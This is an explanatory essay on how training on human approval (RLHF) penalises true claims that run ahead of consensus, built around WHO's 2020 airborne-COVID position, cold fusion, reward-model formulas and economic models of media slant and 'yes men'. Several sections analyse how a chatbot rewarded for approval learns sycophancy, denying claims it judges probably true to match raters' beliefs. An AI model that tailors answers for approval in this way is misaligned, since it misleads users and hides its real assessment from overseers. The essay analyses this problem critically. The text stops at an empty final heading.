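# Human approval feedback and claims that are correct but ahead of consensus

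## Training on human approval, and claims that come before their evidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers pay raters to score or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Raters can judge a factual claim only by what people know and believe at the time. This is good enough for most claims, but it works badly for claims that contradict accepted opinion when they are made and that later evidence confirms.

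### The airborne claim of March 2020

One such claim is that COVID-19 spreads through the air. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". WHO's fact check *Coronavirus* (2020), sent to the press the next day, said that the droplets carrying the virus "are too heavy to hang in the air" and that the claim spreading on social media that the virus was airborne was incorrect. Almost 21 months later, on 23 December 2021, WHO's public Q&A page *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021) listed airborne transmission at short and long range among the ways people catch the virus.

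Suppose a chatbot had told someone in the last days of March 2020 that the virus spreads through the air. (No chatbot trained with RLHF was publicly available then.) A careful rater checking the answer would have found that the World Health Organization (WHO) rejected the claim. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief of 29 March, gave reasons. An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. A laboratory study had found the virus in aerosol, a mist of very fine particles, after three hours, but the researchers had made the aerosol with a high-powered machine that does not behave like a human cough. Genetic traces of the virus in hospital air would not show that the virus there could still infect anyone. The brief allowed for airborne spread only around certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's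 throat.

Epidemic figures also seemed to be evidence against airborne spread. *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators*, a paper from early in the pandemic, noted that each infected person passed the virus to an average of 2.2 to 2.7 others, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, which is airborne. Within households, only 3 to 10 per cent of contacts caught it.

A diligent rater could have found some signs of another view. The same WHO brief mentioned that the US and European centres for disease control recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. UN News' *WHO to issue new brief on airborne transmission* (2020) reports that a group of scientists who disagreed with WHO first wrote to it on 1 April. A rater who read everything might have marked the chatbot's answer as disputed, while one who stopped at the fact check would have marked it as false. In a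 direct comparison, either rater would probably have preferred an answer that repeated WHO's position. This is a reconstruction from documents of the time, as nobody collected such ratings.

*Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO's statements, shows that the agency changed its position in small steps. On 9 July 2020 WHO wrote that short-range aerosol transmission in crowded indoor spaces "cannot be ruled out". In October it wrote that such transmission can occur. In April 2021 it added that aerosols can stay suspended or travel further than a metre, but it did not use the word "airborne" until December.

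Part of the dispute was over the word "airborne". The March 2020 brief reserved it for particles under 5 micrometres across that stay in the air for long periods and infect people more than a metre away. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) acknowledged that disciplines had used the term differently during the pandemic. It dropped the size threshold and defined airborne transmission as inhaling infectious particles at short or long distance. But the change in vocabulary explains only part of the reversal. In its fact check, WHO had told the public that the droplets fall quickly to the floor. On its December 2021 page, it said that aerosols can hang in the air and travel beyond conversational distance. WHO came to accept part of the claim, that people catch COVID-19 by inhaling particles from the air, near the source and sometimes far from it. It still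 described close contact as the main setting for infection.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces WHO's reluctance in March 2020 to a doctrine from the early twentieth century. Public health officials of that period reacted against older theories of "bad air" and came to treat large droplets and touch as the routes for nearly all respiratory disease. Several of the paper's authors had pressed for the airborne view, so this history comes from one side of the dispute. But WHO's own chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said something similar on leaving her post: "We should have done it much earlier, based on the available evidence" (quoted in The Independent, *World Health Organisation chief admits key error*). If she is right, the consensus lagged behind the available evidence for part of that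 time. A rater who defers to the official position will be late both when the consensus is waiting for evidence and when it lags behind evidence that already exists.

### How comparisons become a reward

Training on human approval begins with a model that developers have already taught to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts that earlier teaching as the first stage of the process. Raters then compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and use it to train the language model further.

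In the first step, raters see a question with two or more answers and pick the one they prefer. The record of each comparison contains the question, the winning answer and the losing one, but usually not the rater's reason. The data therefore look the same whether the rater preferred the winner because it was true, because it was clearer or because it was more polite.

The second step turns these choices into a number for every answer. A reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it takes a question and an answer and returns a single score, r. Developers commonly fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same question, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

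P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent with a lead of one point, and 95 per cent with a lead of three. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If nine raters in ten had preferred "COVID-19 is not airborne" to "COVID-19 spreads through the air" in March 2020, the best-fitting scores would put the first answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2 points.

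Lambert explains that the reward model learns which features preferred texts tend to have and can then score answers that no rater has seen. Which features it would learn from the airborne case is an empirical question. It might learn something narrow about one virus, or it might learn that answers that contradict health agencies score badly.

In the third step developers train the language model against these scores. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, and treat it as a set of probabilities over possible answers to each question. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, the process would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting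 point. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the standard form of the goal, which is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the policy before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy shifts probability onto answers that were unlikely under π₀. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀ even when moving further would increase the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same setup to work out when training magnifies a bias in the raters' choices.

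Neither formula includes whether an answer is true or anything that happens after the rater chooses. Truth can affect the reward only through the rater's opinion of whether the answer is true. An approval reward is one that depends on how people judge an answer when they see it. The 2.2-point lead in the example would stay in the reward model after December 2021 unless someone collected new comparisons and refitted the model.

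The effect of this on a model's factual claims is less clear than the formulas suggest. Lambert describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify tastes, and RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers with an automatic check instead of raters, for instance by running a program the model has written. That works where a check exists, but in March 2020 no program could have checked how a new virus spreads. The only quick signal available for such questions was the opinion of a person, or of another model standing in for one.

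### What makes a claim ahead of consensus

Consensus means what most informed people, or the official bodies they rely on, believe at a given time. It need not be unanimous, and in March 2020 it was not. Resolution is the later event or finding that settles whether a claim was true. A claim is ahead of consensus on the day of rating if it meets three conditions:

- it is true;
- raters on that day, following the consensus, believe that it is false;
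- the resolution comes after that day.

Whether a claim is ahead of consensus depends on the date. "COVID-19 spreads through the air" was ahead of consensus in March 2020 but was ordinary public health advice by 2022. The label can also be applied only in hindsight, because the first condition cannot be checked until the third is settled. Raters therefore cannot tell, when rating, which answers are ahead of consensus and which are merely wrong.

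It can also be hard to say when a claim was resolved. The date for airborne spread is October 2020 if it was enough for WHO to admit that aerosols can spread the virus outside hospitals, but December 2021 if WHO had to use the word "airborne". The general point was no longer in doubt by March 2026, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) called the country's initial infection-control guidance flawed for neglecting aerosol spread. Any scheme that rewards being right has to settle the wording of the claim and the test for it beforehand.

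Truth and agreement with the consensus can combine in four ways.

| | Agrees with the consensus when made | Contradicts the consensus when made |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "COVID-19 passes between people in close contact" (March 2020) | "COVID-19 spreads through the air" (March 2020): a claim ahead of consensus |
| **False** | "COVID-19 is not airborne" (March 2020) | "Nuclear fusion can run in a jar at room temperature" (March 1989) |

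Cold fusion is the example in the last cell. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and obtained more heat than any chemical reaction could produce. They attributed the heat to nuclear fusion, which physicists believed to need temperatures of millions of degrees. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and most failed. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy found the evidence for a new nuclear process unpersuasive, and no one has reliably demonstrated the effect since.

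A rater in spring 1989 would have faced much the same situation as one in spring 2020. In both cases, qualified scientists contradicted the accepted view and pointed to laboratory results. The rater can tell that a claim contradicts the accepted view (the right-hand column of the table), but whether it is correct (the row) becomes known only later. Marking down every such claim penalises both the claim of airborne transmission and cold fusion. Whether that is a mistake depends on how many of these claims are correct and how many are wrong.

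### Cases that resemble it

Sycophancy is agreement with the user's view at the expense of accuracy, as when a chatbot agrees with a user who writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A sycophantic chatbot will repeat a mistaken consensus if the user shares it, as a user in March 2020 might have done after reading WHO's tweet. If the user dissents, the chatbot will contradict the consensus instead. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the rate of agreement on questions where the user's implied view is false, so someone must first decide which views are false. A researcher who used WHO's fact check as the answer key in March 2020 would have counted a chatbot as sycophantic for agreeing with a user who suspected airborne spread.

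Later evidence does not settle minority views on values. "It is wrong to eat animals" contradicts what most people in most countries accept, and a rater may well mark it down. Opinion may move towards the claim over the next century, but that would not show it had been true all along, at least not in the way that tracing an outbreak through a ventilation system can confirm a claim about how a disease spreads. Raters' treatment of such views raises questions of fairness and representation that waiting for evidence will not answer.

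Raters mark down some true claims only because their own knowledge is out of date. A rater who thinks that stress causes most stomach ulcers may reject an answer that blames the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, although medicine accepted the bacterial explanation in the 1990s. That question was settled before the rating, so a search engine or a better-informed rater would correct the error. In March 2020, by contrast, no search could have shown that WHO would later accept that COVID-19 is airborne. The line between the two kinds of case is blurred, though. On Swaminathan's account, the airborne claim was moving towards the first kind well before WHO changed its position, because good evidence was available to anyone who weighed it without waiting for the agency.

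Lucky guesses are harder to exclude. Suppose a chatbot picks an outsider's name at random, announces that this person will win the next election, and turns out to be right. The claim passes all three tests, because it was true, raters disbelieved it and the resolution came later. But the chatbot had no evidence that the experts had missed or underrated, and rewarding it would teach the model to make bold guesses. The term is therefore best reserved for claims that rested on evidence available when they were made. Since a single outcome cannot show whether a claim had such support, evaluators need a long run of claims with stated probabilities. They can then check calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the claims come true. For example, if the chatbot gives its outsiders a 70 per cent chance of winning and they win one time in fifty, it was guessing.

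## What a truthful answer says before the evidence is in

Whether a rater is wrong to mark down an early claim depends on what the answer should have said. A model could aim to state what is true, what the consensus holds, or the probability that the available evidence supports. For most questions these aims lead to the same answer, but in March 2020 they led to different answers about whether COVID-19 spreads through the air.

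### Three standards

Under a truth standard, an answer is good if it is true. "COVID-19 spreads through the air" was therefore a good answer even before the evidence was in, and a rater who marked it down made a mistake. But nobody could have applied this standard at the time, and a chatbot that guessed correctly would fully meet it.

Under a consensus standard, an answer is good if it agrees with what informed people or official bodies believe at the time. "COVID-19 is not airborne" met that standard in March 2020, when a rater could have confirmed it on WHO's website in a minute, but it would have failed two years later.

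Under an evidence standard, an answer is good if its confidence matches what the public evidence of the day supports. Suppose the evidence in March 2020 supported a 50 per cent chance that the virus was airborne, and people who followed WHO put the chance at 5 per cent. Both numbers are illustrative, since WHO gave no probability and wrote "FACT". Readers take a flat statement as close to certain, so "COVID-19 spreads through the air" and "COVID-19 is not airborne" would both have gone far beyond the evidence, and by the same amount.

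| Answer in March 2020 | Truth standard | Consensus standard | Evidence standard, if the evidence gives 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "COVID-19 spreads through the air." | Good | Bad | Bad: too confident |
| "COVID-19 is not airborne." | Bad | Good | Bad: too confident |
| "WHO says that COVID-19 is not airborne." | Good, as a statement about WHO | Good | Accurate, but gives no probability |
| "There is about a 50% chance that COVID-19 is airborne." | Unclear: the outcome alone does not make it true or false | Bad | Good |

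The evidence standard can justify a low mark for a claim that later proves true. If a model flatly asserts a hundred claims that each have a 50 per cent chance of being true on the evidence, about fifty will be false. A rater who marks down all hundred, including those that prove true, is penalising a habit that misleads users half the time. But the rater has no such reason to mark down an answer that puts a claim's chance at 50 per cent when the consensus puts it at 5. If the evidence at the time supports 50 per cent, that answer is right even if the claim turns out to be false.

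The difference between a 5 and a 50 per cent chance matters to the person asking. Suppose that keeping the windows open in winter causes a school one unit of discomfort, and prevents ten units of harm if the virus is airborne. Opening them is worthwhile whenever the chance of airborne spread is above 10 per cent, so the school should open them at 50 per cent and leave them shut at 5. It can make that decision before it knows whether the virus is airborne.

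The weakness of the evidence standard is that competent people weigh the same evidence differently. WHO and the scientists who wrote to it in April 2020 disagreed despite having access to much the same studies. A fair rater can therefore judge only whether a probability falls within the range a careful reader could defend. A 50 per cent probability for cold fusion, for example, would have been hard to defend once most attempts to repeat the experiment had failed.

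The evidence standard also fits badly with how developers collect ratings. When the evidence is even, a rater who has to choose between "airborne" and "not airborne" has no right choice, but the reward model will still learn from whichever answer the rater picks.

### Asserting a claim, giving it a probability, reporting a dispute

Raters may misjudge an answer because they misread what it commits the model to. "COVID-19 spreads through the air" commits the model to the claim itself. "There is about an even chance that it spreads through the air" commits it only to a probability. "WHO says that the virus is not airborne, but the US and European centres for disease control recommend airborne precautions for hospital staff" commits it only to what those bodies have published. Only the first answer contradicts a rater who is sure that the virus is not airborne, but that rater might mark down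 all three, reading the second as support for a rumour and the third as an attempt to make it respectable.

Reporting that scientists disagree is the easiest of these answers to defend, but often the least useful. It was true of airborne spread in April 2020 and of cold fusion in April 1989, so it could not have helped a reader tell the two cases apart. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. By that rule, a model that has weighed the evidence and reached a view should give that view instead of only reporting that others disagree, though a model that cannot tell who is right may still say so.

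Whether an answer is truthful also depends on what the user asked. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of someone who asks what a tarot card means. A model can explain the card without endorsing tarot, because both sides understand that the answer is about the card's meaning within the practice. In the same way, "not airborne" is a truthful reply to "What does WHO say about airborne spread?" under any of the three standards. The same reply is doubtful if the user asked how the virus spreads. Askell and Carlsmith also exempt "performative assertions", their term for statements that both sides know are not the speaker's own view. If a user asks for the strongest argument that the virus is airborne, a one-sided essay is not a false statement, and a rater should not score it as one.

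### Who decides what counts as false

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) considered how society might hold AI systems to a public standard. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They recommend truthfulness as the target, partly because people can check it without finding out what a machine believes. They also point out that a system that gains by stating a falsehood can pass an honesty test by coming to believe the falsehood. Rewarding approval might have this effect. If raters rewarded a model for saying "COVID-19 is not airborne", the model could come to believe it and would then pass a test of its honesty.

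Since no system can be right every time, Evans and colleagues propose only that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that systems of the day "should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false". This is close to the evidence standard, because it depends on what a system could have worked out at the time, not on whether the statement later proved true. If the evidence in March 2020 was evenly balanced, flat statements in either direction were negligent. The word "unacceptably" leaves the threshold open, so a one in twenty chance of error may be tolerable in a pub quiz but far too high for a drug dose.

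Evans and colleagues suggest enforcing such a rule through adjudication bodies, which would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies, which would assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful. Companies could set these up themselves, or governments could do it by law. But an adjudication body that took up the airborne claim on 30 March 2020 would have read the same WHO brief as the rater and might well have ruled against the chatbot. Such a ruling would have had much more effect than one rater's low mark.

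Evans and colleagues recognise this danger. They write that nobody fully knows what is true, so any mechanism for judging truth will make errors. If one mechanism becomes the official arbiter, political interests may capture it for propaganda or censorship, or society's beliefs may become fixed by its rulings. They would therefore aim the rules at egregious untruths rather than try to make AI systems conform. Adjudicators should not rely heavily on precedent, so that a ruling made in March need not bind them in July. AI systems should be free, and even encouraged, to propose alternative views and theories as long as they remain truthful. Under these rules, a chatbot could have set out the case for airborne spread in March 2020 and given it a probability, without stating it as fact if the evidence was evenly balanced.

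### What laboratories ask for

AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance for writing them.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training comes close to the evidence standard. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Under these rules, Claude could have given airborne spread a 50 per cent chance while WHO was denying it. It could not have asserted airborne spread on the same evidence, because it must also avoid conveying more confidence than it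 has. Askell and Carlsmith also see a reason for restraint, since Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They ask it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, which in March 2020 would probably have meant giving WHO's position and reasons next to Claude's own estimate.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. One of the Model Spec's values is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports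 that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. "Objectively" could mean reporting WHO's position or weighing the studies independently. The rule about uncertainty favours weighing the studies, because a model that was truthful about its doubts could not have repeated WHO's "FACT".

The new Spec also warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, in a passage quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The passage is about what users want done, such as whether to send an angry email, and does not discuss disputed facts. But raters' scores are a form of immediate approval, so the criticism also applies to training on them.

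Earlier versions of the Spec treated uncertainty as a fairly weak default. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in February 2025, but "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published that October, explains that users or developers have to override a user-level rule explicitly, whereas context alone can override a guideline. A user who wanted one-word answers might therefore have got a plain "no" when the model put the odds at 50%.

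Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. The documents also affect training only if the people or models doing the scoring apply them, and the published instructions for raters are less specific. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI told raters that a truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead the user, but left them to decide what was accurate. Google, by contrast, tells the people who assess its search results that pages on scientific and medical topics should agree with well-established expert consensus where one exists. Although Google's guidelines cover web pages rather than chatbot answers, they show that a large company can write the consensus standard into a rater's instructions.

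### The case for following the consensus

Google's choice to judge answers against the official position has strong advantages. Raters can check an answer quickly, two raters will usually agree, and a developer can audit their work afterwards. None of this holds for the evidence standard, which would require a rater to weigh an aerosol experiment against thousands of Chinese case reports in an hour.

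The consensus standard is also hard to game. A model that learns to sound well reasoned might persuade a rater that thin evidence amounts to a 50 per cent chance, but it cannot persuade the rater that WHO's website contains something it doesn't. The standard also protects users from a model that is confident and wrong, such as one that would have recommended investing in cold fusion in spring 1989.

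The protection is incomplete because official bodies can be overconfident. A model that repeated WHO's fact check would have passed on a confident error to everyone who asked. The official position can also be hard to identify, as when WHO disagreed with the US and European agencies.

A more basic objection is that the consensus standard never allows a model to be the first to say something. The scientists who wrote to WHO in April 2020 would have failed it. A defender can reply that scientists should go first, in journals where their colleagues can check the work, and that a chatbot talking to the public should wait. That policy is reasonable for an encyclopedia but less so for a model that helps a hospital plan its ventilation, since the hospital would have waited almost 21 months for WHO to use the word "airborne". The objection grows stronger as models improve. Evans and colleagues compare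 people who judge a far more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer who hears that birds evolved from dinosaurs. A model that had to follow the consensus among hunter-gatherers could never tell them about this.

An answer can keep many of the benefits of the consensus standard by giving the official position first and the model's own estimate second. For example, a model could say, "WHO says that the virus is not airborne. The evidence is limited, and I would put the chance that it is airborne at about 50 per cent." The rater can check the first sentence that day, and the user knows that the model is departing from WHO's position. Checking the estimate takes longer, because developers would need many such estimates, the outcomes of the claims, and a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the best expected score for stating one's real probability. On the day of rating, the rater can only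 compare the model's 50 per cent with their own reading of the evidence, and a rater who trusts WHO will have an estimate closer to 5 per cent.

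## Why a fair-minded rater marks down a surprising claim

A rater in March 2020 who trusted the WHO would probably have marked down the claim that COVID-19 is airborne. Even someone who cares only about accuracy and reasons correctly from what they know will mark down a claim they find unlikely, so the low mark need not be a sign of prejudice or carelessness. Economists worked out the reasons by studying newspapers and office workers, so applying their results to people who score chatbots is an inference.

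### Judging a source by what it reports

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, asked why newspapers slant their stories towards what their readers already believe. In their explanation, readers want only the truth, but they cannot see how good a newspaper's information is, so they judge it by what it prints. Newspapers with poor information contradict the truth more often. If readers are fairly sure of something, a story that contradicts it is therefore evidence that the newspaper's information is poor. The 2005 working-paper version gives the example of a newspaper that reports a successful cold fusion experiment. A reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has bad information or has misjudged the evidence.

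The same reasoning applies to a rater. Suppose the rater gives a claim, C, a prior of 10 per cent. The answer comes from a source that is equally likely to be good or poor. Good sources are right 95 per cent of the time, and poor ones 50 per cent. The source could be a chatbot, which may be good on one subject and poor on another. Suppose there are 2,000 questions like this, half answered by good sources and half by poor ones. C is true in 10 per cent of each half. If every source honestly reports what its own evidence suggests, the answers come out as follows.

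| Answer | Truth | From good sources | From poor sources | Share from good sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports C | C is true | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| Reports C | C is false | 45 | 450 | 9% |
| Denies C | C is true | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Denies C | C is false | 855 | 450 | 66% |

On the day of rating, the rater sees the answer but not the truth, and so has to add the rows together in pairs. Sources report C 640 times, and 140 of those reports come from good sources. They deny it 1,360 times, and 860 of those denials come from good sources. The rater should therefore conclude:

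- chance that a source is good if it reports C: 140 / 640 = 22%;
- chance that a source is good if it denies C: 860 / 1,360 = 63%.

The rater's confidence in the source started at 50 per cent and fell by more than half when the source reported C, whereas denying C would have raised it. The calculation does not depend on how the rater feels about C.

A good source whose evidence favours C is right 95 times out of 140, so it should assign C a probability of 68 per cent. But if its reward is the rater's estimate of how good it is, it earns 22 for reporting C and 63 for denying it, so it gains by denying a claim that it thinks is probably true.

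People do seem to judge sources in this way. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), people revised their opinion of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was, without being prompted. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a US survey in which nearly 30 per cent of conservatives, but fewer than 15 per cent of liberals, believed all or most of what Fox News said. They also cite a 1979 experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results agreed with their own views. Psychologists often take that experiment as evidence that people like to have their beliefs confirmed, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that it fits Bayesian reasoning equally well. A low mark for an unwelcome claim alone therefore doesn't show whether the rater was biased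 or reasoning correctly from a strong prior.

### How far a newspaper will bend

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the truth is either L or R, and readers believe R has a probability θ greater than 1/2. High-quality newspapers know the truth and always print it. "Normal" newspapers receive a signal that is right with probability π, and can print whatever they like. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that π is greater than θ, so a normal newspaper's signal is worth following even when it contradicts what readers believe. Each newspaper knows its own type and wants readers to think it is high quality, because that will earn it more money later.

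If readers never learn the truth, a normal newspaper does best when its reports look like those of a high-quality one. Suppose θ is 60 per cent and π is 70 per cent. A high-quality newspaper prints R 60 per cent of the time. An honest normal newspaper would print it only 54 per cent of the time, because its mistakes turn more Rs into Ls than the reverse. To make up the missing 6 points, it prints R on some of the occasions when its signal was L. The signal is L 46 per cent of the time, so the newspaper suppresses about 6 in 46 of these signals, or 13 per cent. The general formula for the share of L signals that it suppresses is

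(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

With θ at 65 per cent, the share rises to 20 per cent. Newspapers therefore suppress more contrary evidence when their readers are surer of themselves, and less when their own information is better. This can leave everyone worse off, because readers get less information and newspapers lose the extra money readers would have paid for honest reports.

The result depends on an audience that leans one way. Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider readers who divide equally into two camps with opposite beliefs. A newspaper that serves both camps equally has no reason to slant its reports, because any slant that pleases one camp displeases the other just as much. The same should hold when raters are evenly divided on a claim. But most raters disbelieve a claim that is ahead of consensus, so too few believe it to cancel the penalty.

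### If the truth comes out before the scoring

Suppose instead that the rater learns whether C is true before scoring the answer. The rater can then use single rows of the table. A correct answer gives the source a 66 per cent chance of being good, whether it reported C or denied it, and a wrong answer gives it 9 per cent. The good source whose evidence favours C still does not know the outcome when it answers, but it can work out what to expect:

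- for reporting C: 68% × 65.5% + 32% × 9.1% = 47%;
- for denying C: 32% × 65.5% + 68% × 9.1% = 27%.

Once the rater learns whether the claim was true, a source does better by reporting what it believes. *Spin Cycle*, a Chicago Booth article on Gentzkow and Shapiro's work, explains that surprising reports that turn out to be true increase people's confidence in the source. In the example, confirmation raises the rater's confidence in a source that reported the surprising claim C from 22 to 66 per cent. Confidence in a source that correctly denied C rises only from 63 to 66 per cent, because the rater already expected it to be right.

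If the truth comes out only some of the time, the source has to weigh losing 41 points by reporting C without feedback against gaining 20 with it. Honesty therefore raises its expected score only if the chance of feedback before scoring is above about 67 per cent. Gentzkow and Shapiro find a similar threshold in their model. Above it, newspapers report honestly, and below it they slant their reports more as feedback becomes less likely. For a claim that is ahead of consensus, the chance of feedback before the rating is zero by definition.

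Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for evidence that feedback reduces bias, beginning with weather forecasts, which the public can check the next day. When forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time. But the forecasts may be accurate because few people have strong feelings about rain, or because people use them to make practical decisions. So they turned to American football, where fans care a lot and the result is known within days. Between 1994 and 2000, after allowing for the betting odds, sports editors at the *New York Times* picked one New York team, the Giants, more often than the average team, but picked the other, the Jets, less often. Writers at the *Boston Globe* favoured their local team more than average, though it was not the team they favoured most.

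Studies of company earnings forecasts suggest the same thing. Several found that analysts' forecasts become less biased as the announcement of the actual figures approaches. Another, by Terence Lim, found that analysts are more optimistic about companies with volatile earnings, where an error is harder to detect. Lim thought the analysts were flattering companies to get access to private information. Gentzkow and Shapiro offer feedback as an alternative explanation.

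They also argue that rival newspapers provide feedback by exposing each other's mistakes. To test this, they compared how much speaking time 74 local television stations gave George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 US presidential election. Stations in places with more local news broadcasts divided the time more equally. Each additional broadcast was associated with about a third of a standard deviation less imbalance, and controlling for region, population and income made little difference. Equal time is a rough measure of honesty, though, since a fair account of a week's events might give one candidate more time. All this evidence fits the prediction, but none of it comes from an experiment that changed only the amount of feedback.

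Competition helps only if the rivals are also independent. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers with a single owner and a shared reputation confirm each other's errors, so adding more of them does not reduce bias. Asking a second rater to check the first could fail for a related reason, because both may rely on the same source. In March 2020, that source would probably have been WHO's website.

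### Workers who tell the boss what the boss thinks

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that a similar problem arises inside companies, where workers lean towards their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. The problem comes from the need to give workers a reason to make an effort, so it can arise even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

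In *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson summarises the basic model. A boss wants to know some number, X, such as the best value for part of a design. A worker can study the question and produce an estimate, S, which gets more accurate with effort. The boss also has an estimate, B, which is less accurate. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can tell whether the worker has made an effort only by comparing S with B, and so pays more when the two are close. (With several workers, the boss can also compare their estimates with each other.)

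Paying a worker for matching the boss's opinion rewards honesty as long as the worker cannot find out what that opinion is. Suppose a worker studies a bridge and concludes that it needs 16 supports. If the worker knows only that the boss's opinion is a rough estimate of the truth, 16 is also the best guess of that opinion, so the honest answer earns the most. If the worker hears that the boss has 10 in mind, answering 10 earns the most. The worker then has a reason to study the boss instead of the bridge, and the boss learns nothing new from the answer.

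Prendergast concluded that a company may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports, and that the pressure to conform is likely to lead companies to make more decisions centrally. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disputed the trade-off between effort and honesty in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They showed that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both. If they are right, conformity results from particular ways of paying people, and a better payment rule could remove it.

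Hanson objects that bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain, although in the model a boss should keep B secret until the last moment. He suggests that they may be showing dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. In this respect, chatbot training is more like the real offices Hanson describes than Prendergast's model. WHO's position was public, and a policy that receives scores for thousands of answers can learn what raters tend to believe even if no rater ever states an opinion. Hanson's point about superiors may also apply, since a developer who judges raters by how often they agree with each other gives each rater a reason to follow the consensus, whatever they privately think of an answer.

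### In defence of the rater

In the worked example, the rater is right to doubt C. Only 145 of the 640 answers that report C are correct (23 per cent), compared with 1,305 of the 1,360 that deny it (96 per cent). A rater who gave full marks to every report of C would reward 495 errors along with 145 correct answers. The rater still takes the source into account, since its report raises the probability of C from 10 to 23 per cent, but that is low enough to prefer the denial in a direct comparison.

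This defence is only as good as the rater's prior. If the evidence available to the rater had supported a prior of 50 per cent, good and poor sources would have reported C equally often, and a source would have lost no marks for reporting it. A report of C would have been correct about 73 per cent of the time. If WHO was slow to accept airborne spread, as its chief scientist later said, raters who took their prior from the agency reasoned correctly from a number that was too low. They could hardly be blamed for trusting WHO, but their marks would still have been too harsh.

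Even with a sound prior, turning a rater's judgement into a reward causes trouble because it changes what sources report in future, which a reader's private doubt does not. Suppose good sources learn from their scores to deny C every time, while poor sources keep answering at random. The good sources' accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent, because they now miss every case in which C is true. Their 95 correct reports of C disappear. All remaining reports of C come from poor sources and carry no information, so a rater who sees one should leave the probability of C at 10 per cent. The rater would also be right to conclude that anyone who reports C is a poor source, which makes the penalty even harsher.

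Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that high-quality newspapers always print the truth, so the newspapers in their model do not reach this point. When normal newspapers suppress contrary stories, a larger share of those still printed come from high-quality newspapers, and readers become less suspicious of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro defend the assumption by arguing that honesty among the best newspapers is the only stable outcome under a reasonable test. But a training algorithm does not guarantee honesty. If reporting C lowers the reward, the algorithm will make such reports less likely even when the chatbot's evidence for them is good.

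### Where the argument could fail
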